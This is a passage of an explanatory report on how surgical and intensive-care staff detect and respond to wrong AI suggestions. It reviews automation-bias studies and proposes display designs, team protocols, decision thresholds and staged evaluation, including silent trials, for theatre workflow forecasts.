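Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for six simulated patients with sepsis. Each doctor assessed the patient, chose the doses and then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written to look like AI output. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system had been about to give the doses automatically. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

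The table applies the rates from both experiments to 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. It counts a dose as accepted if the doctor would not have stopped it.

| | Surgeons, gallbladder overlays | Doctors, intensive-care doses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 61 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 692 of 900 | 639 of 900 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are wrong | 8% | 3% |
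| Share of rejected suggestions that are correct | 84% | 76% |

The surgeons' review would reduce the share of suggestions that are wrong from 10% to only 8%, while the doctors' review would reduce it to 3%. In both cases most of the rejected suggestions would be correct, so a high number of rejections is not evidence that staff are catching errors.

The intensive-care result may not carry over to theatre. The doctors had about seven minutes per patient and no time pressure. The unsafe doses were also extreme, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which covers the same simulation, reports that other intensive-care doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A 15-minute error in an operation's forecast finishing time is much harder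 to recognise.

Festor and colleagues also tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often. This suggests that they spotted the error by comparing the recommendation with the dose they already had in mind.

Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), which brought more of the unsafe recommendations to someone else's attention. In theatre, a second opinion could easily take longer than a forecast's three-minute horizon. Colleagues can also make decisions less safe. When a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to talk each doctor out of one decision, two junior doctors gave in and let an unsafe dose through.

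### Agreement with a wrong suggestion may be coincidence

Someone who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) could distinguish mistakes caused by the suggestion from those clinicians would have made anyway. They gave 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care clinicians timed cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Recommendations appeared at the end of each case, and a quarter of them were deliberately wrong.

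In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the clinician was still working on the case. The final answer matched the recommendation in 34 of them, but in 26 of those the clinician had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. In the other eight, the clinician switched to the wrong answer or first gave it after seeing the recommendation. The recommendation may also have stopped clinicians from reconsidering in some of the 26. The acceptance rate in the gallbladder experiment could likewise include surgeons who would have cut in the wrong place anyway.

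The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the AI's summary and recommendation as with no AI support. Whether the recommendation was right had no detectable effect on accuracy, so the benefit may have come partly from making clinicians think again. One emergency doctor said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". But in about a third of the decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

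### Better technique, higher workload

AI assistance can improve performance on average while making some individual judgements worse. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, asked 24 people to outline the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, on six images. The surgeon has to open the sella without hitting the carotid arteries on either side. Participants drew their own outline, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

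Participants' average overlap with the correct outline rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Medical students improved most, from 66.2% to 78.9%, while experts rose only from 73.4% to 74.5%. But the students' outlines got worse on 22% of the images, and the experts' on 17%. These shares are approximate because the paper reports that students changed 25 outlines but their scores changed on 32 images. The researchers chose clear frames, so the test shows little about what happens when blood hides the view.

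*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* continued this line of work with a randomised crossover trial in simulated surgery. Fifteen trainee and four expert neurosurgeons each removed a model tumour with and without a live overlay, at least two weeks apart. The average score for surgical technique was 17.32 without the overlay and 19.79 with it. Trainees improved from 16.60 to 19.20. The paper describes the experts' performance as high and stable, but the published averages imply that they also improved, from about 20.0 to 22.0. Four experts are too few to show whether they benefited less than the trainees.

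The surgeons also rated their workload 19% higher with the overlay (26.42 vs 22.26). The overlay can improve technique and still add to workload, because it gives surgeons useful information but also one more thing to watch and judge. The trial did not report how surgeons responded to wrong overlays, so it cannot show whether they would have noticed them. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery*, saw no significant distraction in the first six live operations with such an overlay. It stayed off until the team pressed a pedal.

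### Why staff miss errors

People follow an AI system's wrong advice either because they miss signs of an error or because they trust its judgement more than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Working conditions in theatre could make both more likely.

Time pressure makes people stay with whatever they saw or decided first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with people who were not experts in the task. When participants saw a wrong AI prediction first, those with less time were less likely to adjust far enough away from it. When they decided first, those with less time were less likely to change their decision after seeing the AI's. A forecast on a theatre screen will often come first, because it is meant to tell staff about an event before they have thought about it.

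Time pressure may worsen the errors people make when they follow wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not increase that rate, but it seemed to reduce accuracy further when the experts relied on the AI. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

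Staff have less capacity to check the AI's output when their attention is divided. The closest evidence from theatre is the higher workload in the pituitary simulation, although that study did not measure missed errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, also warns of attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on the display and misses what is happening elsewhere. A circulating nurse who is counting swabs when a prompt appears has little chance to check it against the operation.

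Even experienced staff can defer to an AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

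The problem also occurs without AI. OR Manager (2025) describes an experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons received cases with a wrong diagnosis from the referring doctor. The researchers saw confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in 26.3% of initial diagnoses and 19.5% of final ones. Screens can also add false precision. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify, and a countdown in minutes and seconds could have the same effect.

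Theatre staff may be better than the average research participant at noticing when the AI is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. The survey also suggests that forecasting tasks may increase the bias because they are harder. But the four prediction studies it cites all used online crowdworkers, so their results could equally reflect a lack of expertise or effort.

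Over the longer term, loss of practice makes errors harder to notice. Fortune (2025) reported on a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had regularly worked with AI became worse at finding abnormalities without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that laypeople doing a mock diagnosis task could keep making a biased system's errors after it was removed. For forecasts, the skill at risk is anticipation. A trainee nurse who has always followed a next-instrument prompt may never learn the surgeon's habits, and so would have no expectation of their own to compare with the prompt. A hospital could check for this by switching the forecasts off for some operations and timing the team's requests.

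Staff can also feel reassured when the system shows nothing. A system that shows only its more certain outputs gives people fewer errors to follow. But *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found with clinicians that this can also lead people to miss more cases.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

Frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the system even when it is right. This is often reasonable. In the Amsterdam blood-pressure study, an immediate alarm at 72 mmHg gave 2.7 false alerts for each true one. At that ratio, responding to every alert is worthwhile only if missing a true one does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a needless response.

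Suppose a next-instrument forecast also gives 2.7 false prompts for each true one. A needless trip takes the circulating nurse out of the room for two minutes, and an instrument that is not ready delays the surgeon by three minutes. For each true prompt, responding to every prompt saves the surgeon three minutes but takes the nurse 2 × 2.7 = 5.4 minutes in needless trips, so the nurse does better by ignoring them all. With one false prompt for each true one, the needless trips would take only two minutes and the nurse should respond.

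A nurse who has learned to ignore the system's prompts would also ignore one for something the surgeon needs urgently to control bleeding. Telling staff to pay more attention will not fix this while most prompts waste their time. The supplier has to reduce the number of false prompts, or limit the system to items for which a delay could harm the patient.

There is little direct evidence from theatre on how quickly this happens. In the blood-pressure trial by Maheshwari and colleagues, clinicians did not intervene after every alert, but the trial does not show whether they had stopped trusting the index or had good clinical reasons.

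### Why a forecast is harder to check than an overlay

Staff can check an overlay against the operating field, but they can judge a prompt such as "stapler in two minutes" only by whether it fits what they expect. Errors are easier to recognise with a reference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to complex heart cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. The reference for a forecast is the event itself, which happens after staff have acted.

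The person who sees the forecast may be the one least able to judge it. The surgeon knows the plan, but the prompt to fetch a stapler goes to the circulating nurse, and the predicted finishing time may go to a coordinator outside the room. The surgeon cannot correct a forecast they never see. The nurse or coordinator could check with the surgeon, but that would cause the interruption the forecast was meant to avoid.

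The closest evidence that staff question a timing forecast comes from the gallbladder study by Guédon and colleagues, where staff judged that most of the live prompts came too late. But the researchers had asked staff for their opinion, which may have prompted them to form one.

Staff can miss some wrong forecasts because acting on them makes them come true. Suppose a surgeon can close a vessel with clips or a stapler and, without a forecast, would use clips in 70 operations out of 100 and the stapler in 30. A poor model predicts the stapler every time, so it should be right in 30 operations. The nurse opens a stapler each time, and in 40 of the other 70 operations the surgeon uses it because it is ready. The forecast then appears to be right in 70 operations, and the team sees only 30 of its 70 errors.

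If clips and staplers work equally well, the harm is mostly the cost of the staplers. If they don't, the forecast has changed the patients' treatment without anyone deciding to change it, and nobody would notice this by checking whether the predictions came true.

### How to test staff with wrong timing forecasts

Researchers could use a simulation to test whether staff notice wrong forecasts, since planting them in real operations would be unethical. Anaesthetists and circulating nurses would follow recorded gallbladder removals in a mock theatre, with a display showing the forecast. The researchers would already know what happens next in each recording. The staff would do their usual work, such as fetching instruments, phoning for the next patient and preparing the last dose of muscle relaxant.

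Each person would see 12 recordings in random order, apart from an opening one with a correct forecast to establish some trust, as in the intensive-care study. The same recording would appear with a correct forecast for some people, a wrong one for others and none for the rest. The main cases might be:

| Display | Recording | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| "10 minutes left" | 25 minutes left, with bleeding in view | Whether staff notice an error that they could have seen |
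| "10 minutes left" | 25 minutes left, with no sign of delay | The effect of an error that nobody could have seen |
| "25 minutes left" | 10 minutes left, with closing under way | Whether staff act before a late forecast tells them to |
| No instrument prompt | Surgeon about to need a stapler | Whether silence delays preparation |

The main result would be the difference between how often staff take the wrong action with a wrong forecast and with no forecast. This avoids blaming the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway. If staff would phone for the next patient too early in 20% of decisions without a forecast and 40% with a wrong one, the usual sample-size formula gives about 80 decisions in each condition. Forty people could each make two decisions per condition, although the study would need somewhat more people if one person's decisions tend to be alike.

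In half of the recordings, participants would write down their own estimate before the forecast appears. The researchers could then calculate its influence with a formula that Festor and colleagues also used:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (forecast − first estimate)

If a nurse first expects 30 minutes, sees a forecast of 10 and changes the estimate to 15, the influence is (15 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the nurse ignored the forecast, and 1 means the nurse adopted it fully. Writing down an estimate might itself make people more resistant to errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* set out to test this effect with 150 laypeople judging whether defendants were guilty. The other half of the recordings would show how staff behave when they don't write down an estimate.

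The same experiment could test the suspected causes. Some recordings would include a phone call and a swab count at the moment the forecast appears, to divide attention. In an earlier training session, one group would get one false prompt for every true one and another group would get three, to see whether the second group later responds more slowly to a true prompt.

An experiment could test whether a forecast changes what the surgeon does, which recordings cannot show. Surgeons would operate on a physical model in which clips and a stapler are both acceptable. The display would predict one or the other at random, and the nurse would prepare the predicted one. If surgeons used the stapler more often when the display predicted it, the forecast would be influencing their choice.

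## Designing the display, the override and the team's rules

Surgeons in one experiment accepted 60.6% of wrong suggestions, so a hospital should not rely on vigilance alone. It can also decide what staff see, when they see it and how they may respond. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from anatomy overlays in pituitary surgery, and much of it is about surgeons' preferences, which may differ from what keeps patients safe.

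### Who sees the forecast, and on which screen

Surgeons seem to want workflow forecasts less than other kinds of help. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) asked 53 surgeons to rate five AI functions from 1 to 5, using still images from robotic surgery on the gullet. Anatomy recognition scored 4.57, while recognition of the current step scored 3.36, the lowest of the five. The researchers suggest making step recognition optional or available on demand. They did not survey nurses, who have more use for knowing which step the operation has reached.

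A London trial plans to show the output to residents and nurses on tablets. According to the registry entry reproduced by the trial-listing site Syfrah (2026), they will see the anatomy, the instruments and the current phase, so that they can anticipate the next steps without the surgeon stopping to explain. This keeps the surgeon's view clear but also means the surgeon cannot correct what the tablets show. The first published cases from the trial did not test this arrangement, because the system displayed only anatomy outlines, on a second monitor that the surgical team controlled.

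An extra screen also makes work for nurses. In *Impact of operating room technology on intra-operative nurses' workload and job satisfaction*, Schouten, Butler and colleagues (2025) asked nurses at a Dutch hospital to compare open, keyhole and robotic surgery. The 19 who completed the workload questions rated robotic surgery highest for mental demand and time pressure. A forecast display is far simpler than a robot, but someone still has to set it up and deal with its faults.

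Nurses expect that job to fall to them. For *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed theatre staff and patients about GoNoGoNet, the safe-zone overlay for gallbladder surgery. The abstract reports interviews with 22 staff and 8 patients, but the results section reports 20 and 6. The nurses wanted to practise setup and troubleshooting outside theatre and asked for a printed tip sheet. They had watched a video of the overlay but had not worked with it.

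Showing the AI's output on a separate screen leaves the surgeon's picture unchanged. In the London operations, Khan and colleagues also took the AI's input video from the main monitor rather than the endoscope's processor, to avoid putting that picture at risk. However, *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, argues that a second interface can disrupt the operation and that information belongs in the displays staff already use. This is a good argument for putting overlays on the surgical video, because they have to line up with the tissue. A predicted finishing time doesn't have to line up with anything in the video, and the people who act on it are mostly not watching the video, so it should go on a screen that the nurse or anaesthetist already looks at and stay off the surgeon's picture.

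### Always on, or on request

Surgeons prefer to decide when an overlay appears. In *Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures*, 38 neurosurgeons ranked display options after trying a web prototype. They preferred switching on the overlay themselves to having it always visible or triggered by an instrument's position. They also preferred thin outlines to heatmaps and filled shapes.

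The surgeons Lia and colleagues interviewed disagreed about when the overlay should be on. Some wanted to switch it on briefly to check their position, some wanted it on throughout, and others wanted it only near a danger zone. One suggested a split display, with the overlay on the trainee's screen and the plain picture on the supervisor's. Eureka, an overlay system under evaluation at St Mark's Hospital in London, lets the surgeon choose between a constant and a pulsing display, according to the hospital trust's article *Eureka moment for surgeon*.

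Surgeons still have to make an effort to interpret a display they control. Those in *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* controlled the overlay with a pedal and still rated their workload 19% higher. In the London operations, which also used a pedal, staff gave the device more attention when it was first used and again when the researchers added outlines of the carotid arteries. The extra attention was probably due to curiosity and may fade.

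A forecast of the finishing time is best shown on request, so that the anaesthetist can make an estimate before looking. This should reduce the influence of a wrong forecast. A next-instrument prompt has to appear unasked, because its main value is to remind a nurse of something the nurse has not thought of. Because these prompts appear unasked, there should be few of them.

### A single time, a range or a label

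Neurosurgeons like an AI system to show how certain it is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons five mock-up additions to an overlay on a still image. A colour map of certainty scored 4.18 out of 5, and a percentage for each structure scored 4.08. A map of the parts of the image the model relied on scored 3.62, and surgeons did not rank it significantly above an overlay with no explanation.

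But respondents were unsure what to do with a percentage. One asked whether 75% was good enough to drill next to the carotid artery. Another said they might accept 80% if the other scores were in the 60s but reject it if they were in the 90s. The colour map avoids the need to choose a cut-off, but some respondents found it too cluttered for live surgery.

Preferences may also depend on a person's job. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. The perfusionists saw a flowchart of yes-or-no checks, a table of probabilities and a description of what would change the advice, and they liked the flowchart best.

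*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such additions change behaviour. The trial randomised 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery, of whom 64 finished. Working online, each clinician outlined the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's outline. One group got only the outline. The other also got an explanation of the model, its earlier publications and labels showing how reliable each outline was. The AI's outlines got worse from clip to clip, except on the last one.

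| Median trust, from 1 to 7 | Outline only | With explanation and labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| AI at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Last clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

The additions left trust unchanged when the AI was good and lowered it further when the AI was bad, as they should. Both groups outlined the sella better with the AI's help, but their average performance did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip. When the AI was inaccurate, scores varied much less in the group with labels. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match), the middle half of that group's scores spanned 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the other group. The narrower spread would make surgery safer if it came from fewer badly wrong outlines, but it could also come from fewer excellent ones.

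On the last clip, where the AI's outline had improved again, the group with labels still trusted it less. This could be sensible caution or distrust that was no longer warranted. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanation. A timing forecast is harder to check than an outline, so a wrong label on a forecast could do more harm.

For a timing forecast, the natural equivalent of a label is a range. A range of 15 to 65 minutes shows the risk that a single time hides, but it is slower to read and hard to act on. The display could instead show each person the point in the range that fits their decision. For that forecast, the coordinator would see "next patient ready in 27 minutes", the best arrival time in the earlier example. The anaesthetist, who has to be ready for an early finish, would see "could end from 15 minutes". The wording has to make the difference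 clear, or two colleagues comparing screens will think one screen is faulty. Nobody appears to have tested such a display in theatre.

### When the system should stay silent

One surgeon told Lia and colleagues that the overlay should appear only at 90% confidence or above. Others wanted it to show levels of confidence, with a yellow zone that would prompt them to slow down. A cut-off hides some wrong suggestions, but staff may assume that it is safe to proceed when no overlay appears.

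Surgeons feared that GoNoGoNet could give false reassurance. One asked whether the overlay might convince a surgeon that the instrument was in the safe zone just before it injured the bile duct. An empty display can also mislead. In a test on 13 patients before the London operations, Khan and colleagues' model outlined the sella well but marked only 13.6% of the area that the carotid arteries occupied in the images, so a surgeon could not take a missing outline to mean that there was no artery.

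A confidence cut-off will also let some unfamiliar cases through. The London display showed a score such as "Sella: 92%", which was the model's average probability across the outlined area. Khan, Adams and colleagues point out that such a score reflects how ambiguous the scene is to the model, not how familiar it is. An unusual operation could therefore get a high score. Methods that measure familiarity often need several runs per video frame, which is slow for live use.

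The team should therefore have a rule to silence the forecast whenever the operation moves outside the tool's intended use, such as when the surgeon switches to open surgery, even if the screen shows high confidence. Within the intended use, the right cut-off depends on what staff will do with the forecast, so there is no general reason to choose 90%.

### How the system shows that it has failed

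In two of the eight London cases, both on the same day, the system did not start because the computer had restarted and then tried to load its software from a network that was not there. The team knew about both failures before surgery and operated as usual. Before each case, staff checked that the right video was coming in, that the software started and drew its outlines, and that the controls responded without noticeable delay.

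A system can pass that check and get worse later. In one London case, a surgeon noticed a lag between the two monitors after the computer had run through two operations in a row. The measured delay was about a tenth of a second, too short to matter for a countdown. A countdown that carried on after the video had stopped would be a more serious fault.

The display needs three distinct messages: "nothing expected within three minutes", "cannot tell" and "not working". It should also show when it last received a usable image, and remove the forecast after a set time without one. If that time is too short, the forecast will vanish whenever someone cleans the lens, and staff will learn to ignore the warning. A hospital can choose the limit by measuring how long cleaning usually takes in its own recordings. These are proposals, and the London trial tested only the check before surgery.

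### Which actions a forecast may trigger

A forecast with a probability is useful only if staff know how high the probability must be before they act. Let B be the gain if the forecast is right and C the loss if it is wrong. With probability p, acting pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

This is a simple case of the approach that Pauker and Kassirer set out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for deciding whether to treat a patient, test further or wait. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, which restates their framework, counts medical harm, distress and lost opportunities as losses, as well as money. B and C must still be in the same unit.

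Suppose that opening a sterile pack wastes $300 if the surgeon does not use it and saves $100 of theatre time if the surgeon does. Opening the pack is then worthwhile if the probability of use is above 300 ÷ (100 + 300) = 75%. At 80%, opening 100 packs gains 80 × $100 and loses 20 × $300, a net gain of $2,000. This rule depends on good calibration. If the surgeon uses only 60% of the packs forecast at 80%, the hospital loses $6,000 per 100 packs.

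Real packs vary widely in price. In *Sterile surgical supply waste identification using asynchronous analysis*, which covers 41 operations on children, staff opened about nine items per operation that nobody used, at an average of $4.85 each. *Sustainability in interventional radiology* cites a study of procedures on the brain's blood vessels in which unused items cost an average of €676 per case. If opening an item that turns out to be needed saves $100, a $5 item is worth opening when the probability of needing it is at least 5%, but a $1,000 device only when it is at least 91%. A universal cut-off of 90% would be right only where a mistake loses nine times as much as a correct action gains.

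The threshold also depends on what else the nurse could do. If the sealed pack is already in the room, most of the delay has been avoided, and opening the pack early might save only another $20. The threshold then rises to 300 ÷ 320, or 94%. For expensive items, it is therefore usually better to fetch the pack early but wait to open it.

The table applies the rule to several actions. The values are invented, and a hospital would have to substitute its own.

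| Action | Loss if wrong | Gain if right | Act above | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a $5 item | $5 | $100 | 5% | Nurse, from a list the surgeon has approved |
| Have the next patient ready | 1 per minute of waiting | 4 per minute of idle theatre avoided | 20% | Nurse anaesthetist |
| Fetch a sealed pack | Nurse away for 2 minutes | Surgeon saved 3 minutes | 40% | Circulating nurse |
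| Open a $300 pack | $300 | $100 | 75% | Surgeon confirms |
| Open a $300 pack already in the room | $300 | $20 | 94% | Surgeon confirms |
| Give or withhold a drug | Harm to the patient | Depends on the patient | No fixed figure | Anaesthetist |

Actions that cannot be undone, or that touch the patient, need confirmation from the surgeon or anaesthetist even when the probability is above the threshold. This is because the formula compares acting now with not acting, and leaves out the option of waiting. If the nurse waits a minute, the surgeon may have decided, and the nurse will no longer have to guess. Waiting is most useful when a mistake would be permanent. For drugs, there is also no agreed measure of how bad it is for a patient to move during surgery or be unable to breathe properly afterwards.

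Asking the surgeon for confirmation causes interruptions, and a surgeon who hears ten questions an hour may start saying yes without thinking. The surgeon can approve a list of cheap items before the operation, so that nurses ask only about the expensive ones. For those, the nurse asks when the forecast reaches the threshold and opens the pack only if the surgeon agrees.

### Rules for the team

The rules have to be short enough for everyone in the room to remember. The table sets out a possible protocol and how much evidence supports each part.

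| Part | What the team does | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Someone says what the system forecasts, who may act on it and when to ignore it | Used in London for an overlay, with practice on a simulator; no comparison with teams that had no briefing |
| Check before surgery | Staff confirm that the video, display and controls work | Used in London, where two cases failed to start |
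| Spoken confirmation | The nurse asks and waits for an answer before doing anything that cannot be undone | Proposed |
| Switching off | A named person turns the system off when anyone asks | Pedal control used in six London operations; a named person is proposed |
| Fallback | The team carries on with a method that needs no forecast | Surgery went ahead without the overlay in two London cases; a fallback for forecasts is proposed |

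Even the parts marked as used have been tested only in a small trial. One surgeon's team performed all the London operations, and four people worked with the system, only one of them a nurse. The trial showed that this team could follow the routine, but it was far too small to show that the routine prevents harm.

For the finishing-time prompt in gallbladder surgery, the briefing might take 20 seconds:

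> The finishing-time prompt is on today. Only the nurse anaesthetist acts on it, and only to phone for the next patient. We ignore it if we change to open surgery. The circulating nurse will switch it off if anyone asks. Once it is off, the nurse anaesthetist will ask the surgeon how long is left.

A prepared instrument can influence the surgeon's choice, so the nurse should word a confirmation carefully. Asking "Stapler next?" encourages the surgeon to agree, whereas if the nurse asks "What will you close with?", the surgeon states a plan before hearing the forecast and the nurse can compare the two. The open question takes slightly longer and may irritate a surgeon who thinks the answer is obvious, so it is best kept for choices that affect the patient or could waste an expensive pack.

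The person with the off switch should be able to reach it without breaking sterility, which rules out the surgeon unless there is a pedal. The circulating nurse is a reasonable choice but sometimes leaves the room, so the team needs a deputy. Nobody should have to justify asking for the forecast to be switched off, and it should then stay off until the operation ends, because arguing about it would distract the team more than working without it. If the forecast display freezes, the nurse should also turn it off and leave the repair until after the operation. The switch must turn off only the forecast and leave the surgical picture and the patient's monitors running.

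The fallback should be something the team already does well. *Critical views for safe surgical phase progression* (2026) describes visual cues for pituitary surgery that would be a suitable fallback for forecasts of the next phase. The cues, which experts agreed on through rounds of voting, confirm that the aims of one phase are complete and that it is safe to start the next. If the surgeon announces each cue aloud, the nurse has a dependable signal to prepare without AI. This signal comes later than a forecast would, so the nurse should already have the sealed packs for the next phase in the room.

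## Introducing a system in stages

A hospital may still not know how a forecasting system will behave in a live operation after testing it on its own recordings, choosing a display and agreeing rules for the team. The safest way to find out is to expose staff and patients to it gradually and stop if a stage goes badly. Two frameworks support this. IDEAL sets out stages for testing new surgical techniques and devices, and DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report when clinicians first use an AI system in patient care. No system that forecasts the next step or instrument from surgical video appears to have gone through all the stages. The most useful example of a staged introduction is the anatomy overlay for pituitary surgery in London, which was first used on patients in 2026.

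### Six stages before routine use

The stopping rules in the table are proposals, and a hospital should put its own figures to them before each stage begins.

| Stage | Question | What to measure | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored local recordings | Is the forecast accurate in this hospital's operations? | Error and coverage by phase, worst errors | A simple rule does as well, or the stated ranges miss too often |
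| Simulation | What do staff do when the forecast is wrong? | Wrong actions with a wrong forecast and with none, workload | Wrong forecasts cause many wrong actions |
| Silent trial | Does the system work on live cases? | Accuracy, delay, failed starts, gaps in the output | Accuracy below the pass mark, or a fault that nobody can explain |
| Display to people who do not control the operation | Can it run in theatre without getting in the way? | Distraction, disruption, how much the output flickers | The surgeon is distracted, or staff act on the output in ways the intended use forbids |
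| Display to those who do | How does it change their decisions? | Forecasts followed and rejected, errors noticed, harm | A wrong forecast leads to an action that could harm the patient |
| Comparative trial | Are patients or the theatre better off? | Idle time, waiting and patient outcomes, with and without the forecast | More harm, or too little benefit to justify the system |

The fourth stage is riskier for a forecast than for an overlay. A trainee who studies an outline of the carotid artery on a tablet doesn't affect the operation, but a circulating nurse who sees a forecast that the stapler is due may affect it by leaving the room or opening a pack. A hospital could start by showing the forecast to a trainee or an extra nurse who has no duties in that operation and writes down what they would have done at each prompt. Comparing those notes with what the surgeon needed would show how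 many trips and packs staff would have wasted by following the forecast.

A new model version, camera, user or permitted action should send the system back to the earliest stage that the change affects. In an interview quoted by The National, Danyal Khan, a surgeon on the London team, imagined the system reassuring him that at this point experts "would probably start moving on to the next phase". That is advice about when to stop working on one part of the operation. Good results for outlining anatomy would not show that the system can give such advice reliably, so the team would have to start again with recordings.

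### What IDEAL and DECIDE-AI require

IDEAL stands for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. It dates from 2009, and Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019), in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation*, added a preclinical stage and a version for devices. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* and *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* describe the stages as follows:

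- Stage 0 is preclinical work, such as tests on recordings and in simulation.
- Stage 1 is the first use in people. It involves a handful of patients and aims only to show that the idea can work.
- Stage 2a covers a small group of selected patients, while the developers are still changing the system and working towards a stable version.
- Stage 2b moves to several centres, to settle which patients the system is for and whether a full trial is feasible.
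- Stage 3 compares the stable version with standard care, usually in a randomised trial.
- Stage 4 is long-term monitoring through registries.

Under IDEAL, surgeons should also tell the hospital what they intend to do before a first operation and report failures as well as successes afterwards, according to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*. Before stage 2a, they should register a protocol that specifies which patients are eligible and which outcomes they will measure.

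None of this guarantees that a system is safe. IDEAL describes the kind of study that suits each stage, but a hospital still has to decide how much error or harm is too much. Researchers also judge for themselves which stage they have reached, and the framework is not widely used and is sometimes used incorrectly.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early live use. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should state the intended use, the software version, how they trained the users and how the output reached those users. They should also report malfunctions, every change to the system during the study, and how often users disagreed with it and why.

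Vasey and colleagues warn that a study can meet every item on the checklist without having good methods. For example, researchers who did not measure how users' performance changed with experience can satisfy the item on this by saying so and giving a reason. A comparison group is optional, because small early studies can seldom show whether a system works better than usual care. The checklist also has no item on users' trust, because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure it.

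The two frameworks fit together except at the silent trial, in which software makes forecasts that nobody sees. The testing of surgical techniques and drugs has no equivalent stage. A surgeon, for example, cannot try a new incision without affecting the patient.

### What a silent trial can find

A silent trial is most clearly useful when a model fails it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to judge whether an infant's swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, the model's area under the curve was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients, this fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen setting, the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

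The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the figure only to 0.51. The main fault was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 0.85. Because the team had used these patients to repair the model, it needed to run a second silent trial on different patients, in which the figure was 0.91. Even then, the model wrongly flagged almost half of the kidneys that had no blockage.

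A new camera or a change in video compression could disable a theatre forecast in the same way, and a test on older recordings would not reveal the problem. Live data can also arrive late, as it did in the silent trial by Jiao and Kannampallil.

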